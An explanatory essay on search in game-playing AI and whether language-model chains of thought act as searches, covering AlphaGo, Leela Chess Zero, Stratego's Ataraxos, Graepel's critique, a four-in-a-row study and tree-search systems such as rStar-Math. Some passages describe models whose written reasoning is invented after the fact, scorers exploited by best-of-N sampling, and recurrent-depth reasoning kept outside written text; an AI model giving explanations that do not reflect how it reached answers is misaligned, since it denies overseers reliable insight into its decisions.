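Monroe and colleagues trained their network on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had played against itself with 600 nodes of search per move. Although the network had already learned from that search, adding a new search still helped. When they put the network inside Leela's own search, the engine gained more than 100 rating points and went on to win tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

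Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the same kind of network through self-play without tree search, so that it would learn to win games instead of imitating a program that searches. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles got better at puzzles but lost about 260 points of playing strength. So far, the strongest searchless networks have gained most of their strength by learning from programs that search.

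A "searchless" chess program runs no search around its network, but the network itself may look ahead in some way. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports results from a probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's internal activity. In puzzle positions, a probe on Leela's network could predict the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, depending on the position. But a network has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass takes the same amount of computation in every position, while a search can run longer in hard ones.

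### When the opponent's pieces are hidden

AlphaGo's search relies on both players seeing the whole board. In poker, the value of a bet depends on which cards the opponent may hold and on how the player would have bet with other cards. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm found a way to search in this setting, and their program Libratus beat top professionals. The method works for poker because a player in Texas hold'em can have only 1,326 hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of more than 10³³ possible arrangements for Stratego, a war game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces.

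DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, therefore did without search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it reached the level of human experts through self-play alone. Sokota and colleagues put search back. Their program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It chooses a move as follows:

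1. A network trained on the program's own games guesses many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these guesses for up to 40 moves, with its policy choosing for both sides, and a value estimate scores the positions it reaches.
3. The program shifts the policy's probabilities towards the moves with better average scores, but only by a limited amount, and draws its move from the result.

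The search took about 1.26 seconds on one processor, roughly 300 times as long as using the policy alone, and raised the Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. That 123-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about two-thirds against the version without search. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo can understate differences in Stratego, where good players have to randomise. Still, most of the program's strength seems to come from self-play training. In a smaller variant of the game, the policy without search had already beaten Niemeijer 26 to 21, with 3 draws. With search it won 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although by then he had 50 games' experience of its style.

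The limit in the third step, which keeps the result close to the original policy, is essential. When Sokota and colleagues removed it, the program still took 1.26 seconds per move, but its rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the policy without search. The simulated opponent is the program's own network, so a search without the limit finds moves that exploit that network's habits and fail against other opponents.

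In the table, the rows for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero come from the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues and share a scale, but ratings in the other rows can't be compared across games or experiments.

| Program | Search per move | Policy alone | With search | Expected score of the policy alone against the searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 5 seconds | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 in a million |
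| Braun's network, chess | 100,000 simulations | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 2% |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 4% |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | 1.26 seconds | 2,095 | 2,218 | 33% |

Strong play doesn't always require search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information, trained by plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. The policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

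### One long answer or many

The language-model result that drew the most attention was that o1's accuracy rose with thinking time. OpenAI reported a similar rise with more reinforcement learning. A model can use its thinking time to write one longer chain of thought. It can also answer the same question many times independently. A program then either takes the most common final answer (majority voting) or has a verifier or scoring model pick the best attempt (best-of-N).

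Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared such methods on 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easier problems, where a first attempt was likely to be on the right track, having the model revise its answer several times in a row could work better. Harder problems more often needed a different approach, which favoured independent attempts or a guided tree search. Choosing the best method for each level matched the accuracy of best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation, not counting the considerable amount needed to estimate difficulty.

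In the same study, a model with extra computation beat one about 14 times larger on problems the smaller model could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra computation helped very little, and a larger model helped more. As in Hex, the balance also depends on how much the model is used. Snell and colleagues found that extra computation compares best with a larger model when the model will generate few tokens relative to the number it was trained on. With heavier use, the larger model does better on hard questions.

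Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared one long chain with voting among separate attempts on a reasoning model, s1.1-32B. They set the length of the chain themselves, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, so Lambert's objection to o1's chart, that sorting answers by their natural length could produce the same slope, doesn't apply. For the same number of tokens, a longer chain improved accuracy more than voting did. But voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster, because separate attempts can run in parallel while a model must write a chain one token at a time. Braun's chess program involved a similar trade-off between finishing sooner and letting each step use the results of earlier ones.

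Voting can also make answers worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 50%. A vote over hundreds of attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer. A reliable verifier would solve this, since it needs only one correct attempt. With an unreliable verifier, more attempts mean a greater chance that one of them is wrong in a way that gets a high score. Snell and colleagues first trained a scoring model on public data about another model's solutions, and found that even best-of-N easily exploited it. Without its limit, Ataraxos failed for much the same reason when it searched harder against a flawed model of its opponent.

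Some commercial systems now work in parallel too. Google describes Gemini's Deep Think mode as generating many ideas at once and revising or combining them before it answers. Unlike votes, these separate lines of reasoning can influence each other, but the description leaves out how many there are and how the system chooses between them. Companies commonly offer thinking time as a setting. A higher setting could mean a longer chain, more chains or both, and users usually can't tell which they are getting.

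### Whether similar curves mean a similar mechanism

*o1 a technical primer*, an article on the Alignment Forum, treats the rise in o1's performance with more computation at test time as a sign that OpenAI had found a way to scale search. It accepts that o1 runs no explicit search algorithm and proposes that the model learned to search implicitly in its chain of thought. This may be true, but the rise in performance is poor evidence for it.

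In Jones's Hex experiments, a program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two games in three. Jones compares this to a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as their computation allows and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. This game involves no planning, evaluation or learning, yet it gives nearly the same result. Jones wonders whether Hex programs might in effect draw from a pool of strategies, but he says the match could be a coincidence.

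Repeated guessing gives language models a similar curve. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, that is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and nearly 100% for a thousand. Given a perfect verifier, accuracy would rise steeply with computation even though no attempt used the results of the others. AlphaGo's simulations do use earlier results, since each one updates the averages and visit counts that guide the next, but a plot of strength against computation doesn't show this.

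A real tree search can also produce almost no gain. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports a rating of 1,467 for a chess network that predicted moves directly and 1,469 for a program that used 100 simulations of MCTS. In a second comparison of this kind, the ratings were 1,075 and 1,186. A network trained to predict the game's upcoming moves as well as its own next move was rated 542 points higher than the second search program, without building a tree. According to the paper, MCTS relies on a robust value model.

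AlphaZero's search plainly works in chess, but *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that its authors knew of no language model that played chess at competition level by reasoning in text. The best at the time was OpenAI's o3, which had won an exhibition between language models in 2025, while the chess engine Leela Chess Zero was rated 3,444 in April 2026. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a chain of thought is a search, because a model that proposes poor moves or misjudges positions would play badly even if it searched, as Braun's compressed network suggests.

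## Whether a chain of thought is itself a search

Reasoning models often write sentences like "that fails, let me try another way", which resemble a running commentary on a tree search. Accuracy curves and playing strength can't show whether a chain of thought is actually a search. The text is better evidence, but interpreting it first requires a definition of search.

### Four conditions

For this comparison, a process is a search if it does four things:

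1. It keeps several alternatives open instead of following only one.
2. It evaluates the alternatives it considers.
3. It has a rule for choosing which alternative to extend next.
4. It lets what it finds further along flow back to the first choice and change it.

Independent attempts followed by a vote don't count as a search, because no attempt affects what the model tries next. A list of possible moves with a comment on each doesn't count either if the model had already settled on its move before writing the list.

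AlphaGo meets all four conditions by design, through its tree, its evaluations, the PUCT rule and the backup step. A reasoning model has no separate part for any of these jobs, so any search in its chain of thought has to happen through the tokens it writes.

A search can be much simpler than AlphaGo's. Depth-first search, a textbook method, follows one branch until it succeeds or gets stuck. If it gets stuck, it goes back to the last fork that has an untried branch. It needs no value network or visit counts. A chain of thought could therefore be a search without resembling Monte Carlo tree search.

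Suppose a model has to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7 and 8, using each once. An invented but typical chain of thought might run:

> 4 × 7 = 28, which leaves 8. 28 − 8 = 20, too low. 28 + 8 = 36, too high. That fails, so I'll try another way. 8 + 7 = 15, which leaves 4. That doesn't look promising. What about 7 − 4 = 3, which leaves 8? 3 × 8 = 24. So the answer is 8 × (7 − 4).

These few lines imply a tree with three branches at the root:

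```
4, 7, 8
├── 4 × 7 = 28   (28 and 8 left)
│   ├── 28 − 8 = 20   wrong
│   └── 28 + 8 = 36   wrong
├── 8 + 7 = 15   (15 and 4 left)   dropped
└── 7 − 4 = 3    (3 and 8 left)
    └── 3 × 8 = 24    correct
```

The alternatives remain available because the model can always return to the original three numbers. The text also contains two kinds of evaluation. Seeing that 20 is not 24 is an exact check of a finished attempt, while dropping 15 and 4 without trying them is a judgement about an unfinished one. AlphaGo used its value network for this second kind of evaluation. The judgement here is correct, since no operation turns 15 and 4 into 24.

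The rule for choosing the next branch is harder to find. If there is one, it is somewhere in the model's weights, which made "7 − 4" a likely continuation at that point. The text doesn't show whether the earlier failures influenced this choice or whether the model would have written "7 − 4" without them.

Puzzles also make the last condition easy to meet. Once one branch succeeds, the model only has to copy it into the answer. In a game, a promising line fails if the opponent has a good reply, so finding that reply two or three moves deep has to lower the model's estimate of the first move. A model could write out the damaging reply and still play the move. Games are therefore a stricter test of whether a chain of thought is a search.

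### Graepel's argument

In autumn 2026, Thore Graepel explained in *MIT Technology Review* why he rejects the comparison with AlphaGo. The Japanese site ASCII.jp carries a summary under his byline, *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？* (2026), and Sina Technology's *AlphaGo核心作者* (2026) recounts the whole argument and the dispute that followed.

Graepel attributes Move 37 to AlphaGo's search, though people often describe it as a flash of machine intuition. He says the search chose a move that the policy network alone would not have chosen. Using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, he calls the networks AlphaGo's System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and the search its System 2, which is slow and deliberate.

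This premise is sound, but it proves less than it might seem to. The search relied on the value network's judgements, so it made better use of trained intuition rather than replacing it. Graepel accepts this and says that neither search nor intuition would have been enough alone. Move 37 shows only that the 2016 policy needed a search to find the move. A network trained on the results of searches can learn to suggest such moves without searching, as some chess programs do.

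His next premise is that a chain of thought is just more next-token prediction. He grants that it has brought real gains, especially in mathematics and programming, but he says the model produces the intermediate steps by the same process as the answer, running it for longer. This correctly describes the basic reasoning model.

He concludes from this that language models have no separate reasoning mechanism, and that a chain of thought extends their intuition without turning it into deliberation. The argument has a gap, because the way a system produces each step doesn't determine what a long series of steps can accomplish. AlphaGo's search also repeats a few simple operations thousands of times, and Dean quotes a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". If what a model writes after "that fails" depends on the failure in the right way, then next-token prediction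 is carrying out a search. Graepel is right that the same network would then be proposing, judging and choosing, but he still has to show that these jobs need separate mechanisms.

Part of his answer is a list of three things that chatbots lack:

- They keep no explicit record of the hypotheses they are considering, their confidence in each, and the questions still open.
- They don't separate what they know from how they use it, because both are in the same weights.
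- Their explanations are often invented afterwards, so that the route they report is not the one that led to the answer.

A chain of thought provides some of the missing record. The puzzle text lists what failed and what remained, although a model need not keep such a list complete or use it. The lack of separation matters for auditing a decision, but it doesn't rule out a search, since one network could do several jobs. The most serious objection is that the explanations may be invented. If the written steps don't lead to the answer, nothing in them affects the first choice, and the text only resembles a search.

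Graepel wants a system that keeps an explicit record, as AlphaGo's tree did, of what it has established, what it doubts, what it has ruled out and what it still needs to find out. Each reasoning step would change the record, and an independent judge would score the step by how much uncertainty it removed. Language models would suggest steps and help to assess evidence. Graepel left Google DeepMind to pursue this approach and started a lab in London. In *Metis Reasoning*, Constantin (2026) reports on the lab and quotes one of its co-founders as saying that models' arguments "basically can't be trusted". Graepel's commercial interest is a reason to check the factual claims in his argument against experiments.

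### Duvenaud's reply

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied on X that all three charges also apply to people, who can't inspect their own state of mind, don't store knowledge apart from the means of using it, and often invent explanations after the fact. He asked whether he himself could reason by Graepel's standard.

According to Sina Technology, Graepel answered that people don't reason well unaided, but do better with pen and paper, and better still when they follow the scientific method. He said it was important to structure the process instead of following a stream of consciousness. Duvenaud replied that language models might reason, by Graepel's definition, once they had similar tools, and suggested that Graepel was planning to build this.

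If people need paper and method to reason well, a language model's need for them is no evidence that it can't reason. This exchange therefore narrows Graepel's claim to one about what has to surround the model. A chain of thought already works somewhat like paper, since the model can read back what it has written. Graepel could reply that paper doesn't impose a method, and that a model writing freely is following a stream of consciousness on the page. That worry is reasonable, but it is about how well a model uses its text, which can be tested.

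Another critic told Graepel that models were already so capable that the question was laughable or irrelevant. Graepel asked whether they were reliable where nobody can check the answer, whether they had produced powerful new scientific theories, and whether the critic would let one decide on a medical treatment. The critic conceded that models didn't yet meet these standards, but blamed current methods of reinforcement learning rather than the design of the models. Graepel doesn't expect more training of the same kind to be enough. He told another reader that the leading labs are betting on scale and that auditable reasoning needs a different architecture.

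Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, praised Graepel's article and said that real reasoning has to involve search, which language models can't do. *Reasoning is not search*, an online essay, disputes the first claim. It uses a chess combination from one of its author's own games to argue that human-like reasoning is not search, or at least not the kind that game programs use. If the essay is right, a model could fail all four conditions and still reason. Evidence about search would then settle whether a chain of thought does what AlphaGo's tree search did, but not whether language models reason.

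### Teaching a model to search in writing

Some researchers go further than Graepel and hold that language models can't plan at all, because writing one token after another can't support systematic search and backtracking. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, attribute this view to Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues. In two experiments from 2024, researchers trained networks to write out searches token by token, which counts against the strongest form of this view.

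In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a number puzzle like the one above. They ran simple search programs on many puzzles and recorded each full run as text, including dead ends and backtracking. They trained one small language model on these records and another only on the correct solutions. The model trained on full runs solved about 25 percentage points more of the puzzles than the other. After further training on its own successful attempts, the full-run model also solved 36% of the puzzles it had previously failed, including some that none of the original programs could solve.

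Searchformer applied the idea to A*, the path-finding method that outsiders thought the name Q* referred to. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a network to write down each step of an A* search before giving its plan, in mazes and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. They then sampled many of its searches, kept shorter ones that still ended in the best plan, and trained the network on those. The network found an optimal plan for 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, using up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from.

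A network that writes only tokens can therefore search, and can even learn to search more efficiently than the method it learned from. But in both cases the researchers trained the network on text full of searches. Ordinary reasoning models learn from human writing and from rewards for correct answers, so they might do something quite different.

Gandhi and colleagues came closer to that case in 2025 with *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen reached an accuracy of about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen's text already showed habits such as checking a result and going back after a failure more often than Llama's did. When they trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. The examples worked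 about as well when their final answers were wrong.

That last result is the most informative because wrong solutions can't have taught Llama the answers, so it must have benefited from the way they proceeded. This is good evidence that backtracking and checking help a model that is learning to solve puzzles, though it comes from small models on a task where one successful branch is enough.

### Four in a row

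Chen and colleagues moved the test to a two-player game, a version of four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. Unlike in Connect Four, pieces don't fall to the bottom of a column. The game is less common online than chess or Go, so a model is less likely to have memorised good moves.

Twenty-seven language models played each other, four games per pair, for 1,404 games in total. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 chains of thought from the 14 models whose full text was available. GPT-5 turned each one into a tree, using only the moves that the text named. If a player wrote about a move and two possible replies to it, the tree had one branch at the root and two below it. The trees closely matched ones that people had drawn from a separate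 sample of texts.

Models that built larger trees tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Its weights were the same in both settings, so the extra deliberation must have caused the improvement.

But the trees were shallow. Chen and colleagues recorded how many moves ahead each tree went at its deepest point, counting both players' moves. The models' average depths ranged from 1.00 to 3.48, with a mean of 1.78. An earlier study estimated that people playing the same game look four to six moves ahead, with depth increasing with skill. The comparison is rough, because that study inferred depth from the moves people chose, while Chen and colleagues read it from what the models wrote.

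Models that considered more first moves won more often. After controlling for this breadth, Chen and colleagues found no detectable effect of depth. They could easily have missed a modest benefit, though, because they had so few models and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

Their main test concerned the last of the four conditions, whether discoveries deep in the tree affect the first move. They built several simple models of how a player might choose. Each scores a position with the same formula, which counts features such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces. The models differ in how they use the tree:

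- The full-tree model scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works back to the root. At each level it assumes that the player picks the best continuation and the opponent picks the worst one for the player.
- The myopic model scores the position right after each first move and ignores everything below it.
- The discount model mixes the two, with an adjustable weight on the deeper positions.
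- The no-tree model ignores the written tree and scores every legal move.

All of them convert scores into probabilities, so a move with a higher score is more likely but not certain. Their predictions can differ widely, as an example with invented scores shows. Move A creates a strong threat and scores +3 at first, but the opponent has a reply that lowers the score to −5. Move B scores +1 both before and after the opponent's reply.

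| How the player uses the tree | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of playing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Discount, with equal weights | −1 | 1 | 12% |
| Full tree | −5 | 1 | 0.2% |

The myopic model predicted every language model's moves in the comparison better than the full-tree model did. On the turns where the two disagreed and one of them was right, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. Although the language models wrote about later moves, they mostly chose as if they had not considered them. The earlier study had found that the full-tree model was better at predicting human players' moves.

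The full-tree model could fit poorly even if a language model acts on its own lookahead, because the language model might judge the deeper positions differently from the formula. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by trying other sets of features. They also deleted selected paragraphs from chains of thought, and the results again indicated that the choice of move depended mainly on the text about first moves and much less on the text about later ones.

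Judged by the four conditions, these models kept alternatives open and evaluated them, but what they found deeper in the search seldom carried back to the root. AlphaGo has a backup step for this purpose. The tournament included models such as DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have long since surpassed, and the analysis had to leave out the strongest commercial models of its time. Today's models may make better use of their chains of thought.

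### Go problems and Go in words

*TsuGO* (2026) is a benchmark of tsumego, or life-and-death problems in Go, in which a player must save a surrounded group of stones or capture one. A group is safe if it can enclose two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The relevant moves all lie in one corner or along one side, but each reply can change which moves make sense next, so a solver has to work through several sequences of moves.

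*TsuGO* is designed to measure how a model organises its search rather than how well it plays. Most tests of reasoning assess the final answer, errors in individual steps or unnecessary repetition. *TsuGO* also examines how a model divides its effort among branches in which an opponent resists. Researchers can check the variations the model writes down against reference solutions and with a Go engine, and can control which candidate moves it has to consider. This helps to distinguish a model that lacks the Go knowledge to think of the right move from one that searches badly, spending its effort elsewhere even when the right move is among its candidates.

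Using Go has a drawback that Chen and colleagues avoided. Books and websites are full of life-and-death problems, so a model may just remember the right move for a certain shape. Examining the branches as well as the answer reduces this risk, although a model could also have memorised the standard variations.

The language model LoGos shows why playing strength is a poor guide to whether a chain of thought is a search. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes how its developers trained it on a mixture of structured Go expertise and general chains of thought, then applied reinforcement learning. LoGos discusses the position in ordinary language before it names a move, and plays at a level comparable to human professionals. Most general-purpose language models had struggled to reach even a beginner's level.

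LoGos writes about possible continuations, and this could be a search in words. But AlphaGo Zero's network played well even with its search switched off, and LoGos might likewise have learned to recognise good moves and then write a suitable discussion around them. To tell the difference, researchers would have to make LoGos answer without its discussion and measure how much strength it loses. A more precise test would be to insert a false refutation of the best move into the discussion and see whether LoGos still plays that move.

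### Whether the written steps lead to the answer

The doubt about LoGos applies to every chain of thought. A model might compute its answer inside the network without relying on the text it writes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, that seems to support this. In leading open-source reasoning models, 30% to 60% of the steps written for mathematics problems had "minimal causal impact" on the answer. Removing half the steps barely reduced accuracy.

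The finding is weaker evidence against the idea of a written search than it first appears, because most of the paths explored in any search lead nowhere. In the number puzzle, the text would still support 8 × (7 − 4) if everything about 28 and 15 were deleted. AlphaGo would also often have played the same move without a random half of its simulations, yet the search mattered, since removing all of it made the program far weaker. Steps can also be redundant. If a model works out a result and then checks it, deleting either passage alone may not change the answer, even though deleting both would.

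A failed attempt may also help by prompting the model to try a better branch. An experimenter can't detect this effect by deleting the attempt after the model has already switched, and would have to change the attempt and let the model continue writing from there.

Several results show that the chain of thought as a whole matters. Longer chains gave better answers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and GPT-OSS-120B won more games when it deliberated more. Neither result shows what the extra text contributed, since writing more tokens gives a model more computation regardless of their content. Gandhi and colleagues tested length separately in their experiments with Llama. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text didn't produce the improvement that examples of backtracking and checking did.

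The written trees' success at predicting moves in four-in-a-row is weaker evidence than the results from deleting paragraphs, where the experimenters changed the text and observed the effect on the choice. All the models that used the trees predicted moves better than the one that ignored them. But a player nearly always mentions the move it goes on to make, so the tree narrows the choice from dozens of squares to a handful. That would help prediction even if the player had chosen its move first and written the discussion to suit it.

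Together, the experiments suggest that a chain of thought often affects the answer, though not every part of it does. Models can search in writing when solving puzzles, and doing so helps them. In the one game where researchers have compared written search trees with the models' moves in detail, the moves depended mostly on comparing first moves and little on looking further ahead.

The text may also leave out some of the search. Researchers using probes have found signs of lookahead inside chess networks that produce no text, and a language model could do something similar between tokens. Some newer designs give models more room to do this. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. A network with recurrent depth generally passes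 its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If such a model compares alternatives during those passes, a tree drawn from its text will miss them, and researchers will have to look for the search inside the network.

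## Tree search built around language models

An ordinary program outside the language model can run the search, instead of the model searching in its chain of thought. The program builds a tree with a piece of text at every node. It prompts the model for possible continuations, scores them and chooses which one to extend next. The model serves as the policy network did in AlphaGo. This is the most literal adaptation of AlphaGo's method, and researchers have tried it since 2023 with mixed results.

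### Moves, scores and endings for text

The rules of Go define what a move is, when the game ends and who has won. Anyone who builds a search tree out of text has to define the equivalents themselves.

Most designers define a move as something between a single token and a whole solution, such as an equation, a sentence, a paragraph or a fixed number of tokens. A single token could serve as a move, since the model already gives every token a probability, but a token such as "the" reveals almost nothing about whether a solution is going well, and a long solution would be tens of thousands of moves deep. A whole solution is easy to check, but treating it as one move leaves only separate attempts, with no tree to search. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) recommend pieces small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates, but big enough for it to judge their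 prospects.

There are three common ways to score a node. The program can have the language model finish the solution from that point and compare the result with the known answer, much as AlphaGo's rollouts played a game to its end. This method is mainly useful in training because it needs a known answer. The program can also use a process reward model, which is a network trained to score the steps of a solution, or ask the language model itself to evaluate the partial solution.

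A branch ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a length limit. The program may also abandon a branch with a low score, which saves computation but can throw away the right answer.

### The trees of 2023

Yao and colleagues tested their method on the Game of 24, a four-number version of the earlier puzzle with 4, 7 and 8. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program prompts GPT-4 for possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. In a separate request, GPT-4 rates whether the remaining numbers can still make 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings per candidate, keeps the five best candidates and repeats the process from each. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

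The tree solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles, while GPT-4 with an ordinary chain of thought solved 4%. This compares a single attempt with a search that calls the model many times. In a fairer test, GPT-4 wrote 100 separate chains of thought per puzzle, and the puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. GPT-4 solved 49% this way. The tree's reported price was higher, at $0.74 per puzzle compared with $0.47 for the 100 chains, even though it generated fewer tokens (about 5,500 per puzzle compared with about 6,700).

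The tree does better because it can drop a bad first step and use the tokens on other branches. About 60% of the separate chains had already failed after their first step, often just three words such as "4 + 9", but each chain still continued to the end.

Small crosswords were harder to search. The program filled in one word at a time and went back when GPT-4 rated a remaining clue as impossible to fill. It got 60% of the words right, but only 20% when Yao and colleagues stopped it from going back. Some of GPT-4's ratings were wrong. It treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda", and errors like this made the program abandon branches. Without this pruning, the search completely solved three crosswords that it had otherwise missed, but it got fewer words right overall.

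Tree of Thoughts draws little on AlphaGo. Yao and colleagues trace the idea to Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s described problem solving as a search through a tree. Their program uses simple textbook searches that don't count visits or average results back to the root. They left MCTS for future work.

Shibo Hao and colleagues were already using a search based on MCTS in Reasoning via Planning (RAP), where the language model also served as a world model, predicting the situation each step leads to. Yao and colleagues considered RAP's tasks simpler than their own. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) introduced TS-LLM, which followed AlphaZero more closely. It used search in training as well as in answering, and extended the search to trees in which each move is a single token.

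These early systems used models that had not learned to reason at length. On GSM8K's school-level problems, GPT-4 already scored 86% with a chain of thought, and tree search raised the score only to 90%. Since then, reinforcement learning has trained even small models to try, reject and replace steps within a single chain, so tree search now has to improve on a much stronger baseline.

### A tree that writes training data

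*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, January 2025) used MCTS both to answer questions and to train the models that guide the search, which is much closer to AlphaZero's method. Its main policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and it trained a second model of the same size to score steps.

Each node holds one step of a solution, written as a sentence and a piece of Python code. The program discards any step whose code doesn't run. This catches some errors immediately, though code can run perfectly and still be the wrong approach. To generate training data, the search works as follows:

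1. At each node, the policy writes eight candidates for the next step.
2. The program follows promising candidates until the solution reaches an answer.
3. A correct answer counts +1 and a wrong one −1. The program adds this result to the total of every step along the path.
4. It repeats the process, usually 16 times per problem, choosing branches by their average result and how often it has tried them.

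The selection rule is an older relative of PUCT called UCT:

score = Q + c · √(ln N / n)

Here Q is a step's average result, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and ln is the natural logarithm. Guan and colleagues set c to 2. Suppose the parent has had 16 visits. A step that led to three right answers and one wrong one has an average of 0.5 and a score of 2.17. A step tried once, with a wrong answer, has an average of −1 but a score of 2.33, so the program tries it again. This is sensible because a language model can have a good idea and still get the wrong answer through an arithmetic mistake. UCT contains no prior, but the policy still influences the search because it generates the candidate steps and tends to generate those to which it assigns high probability.

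Guan and colleagues ran the search on 747,000 problems, then trained a new policy on the two best correct solutions to each solved problem. They trained the scoring model on pairs of good and bad steps, then repeated the process with the improved models. Over four rounds, the share of olympiad-level problems that the search solved rose from 21% to 81%, with extra searches on the hardest ones in the last round.

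Starting the loop took a lot of computation. Guan and colleagues present the method as working without distillation (learning from a stronger model's output), but the solutions for the first round came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion weights. Generating them took about two weeks on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 27,000 processor-hours. The later rounds used the small models and took roughly 19,000 processor-hours on older A100s. By the fourth round, the small policy model scored slightly higher than the large model on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems (78.4% against 75.3%).

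The table separates the effects of training and search on MATH and on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. When it used search, the system wrote eight solutions per MATH problem and 16 per AIME problem, then chose the solution its scoring model rated highest.

| System | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 58.8% | 0% |
| After four rounds of training, no search | 78.4% | 26.7% |
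| The same model with search | 89.4% | 50.0% |
| The same model with search, 64 solutions | 90.0% | 53.3% |

In the last row, a small model matched OpenAI's o1-mini on MATH and scored just below it on the AIME. It reached most of that performance with fewer solutions, and its gains on both tests were levelling off by 64 solutions.

### What the search added to sampling

Guan and colleagues compared their search with best-of-N, in which a scorer picks one of several independent attempts. With the same policy and the same number of finished solutions, search scored 89.4% on MATH and best-of-N scored 82.6%. On the AIME, the scores were 50.0% and 26.7%.

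But for the same number of solutions, the search probably used much more computation than best-of-N. It generated an average of 15,693 tokens per AIME solution, including the candidates it rejected. Guan and colleagues had trained the policy on texts of no more than 4,096 tokens, so an independent attempt was probably much shorter. With the same amount of computation, best-of-N could have had several times as many attempts.

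The two methods also used different scorers. Best-of-N used a model that scores only finished solutions, and on the AIME it did no better than the policy's single attempt. This suggests that the scorer was poor at identifying correct solutions, which more attempts wouldn't have fixed. The search used the model that scores steps, so some of its advantage may have come from more accurate scoring rather than from the tree. Guan and colleagues conclude that the scorer largely determines the limit on performance once the policy is reasonably strong. Four policies that scored between 68% and 78% on MATH unaided all reached between 85% and 90% with the same scorer.

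In the Game of 24, by contrast, the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the judgements. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 judged them, the tree search solved 64% of the puzzles. With the roles reversed, it solved only 31%. It is fairly easy to see whether two or three numbers can make 24, so judging a step is easier than proposing a good one. In competition mathematics, judging an unfinished solution may be the harder part.

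The tree seems to have produced better training examples than independent sampling, though Guan and colleagues didn't match the computation spent on producing them. A policy trained on solutions from the tree scored 78.4% on MATH, compared with 73.4% for one trained on the best of 32 independent attempts and 72.4% for one trained on randomly chosen attempts. On the AIME, the scores were 26.7%, 13.3% and 10.0%, but the test had only 30 problems, so the tree's lead over the best independent attempts was four problems.

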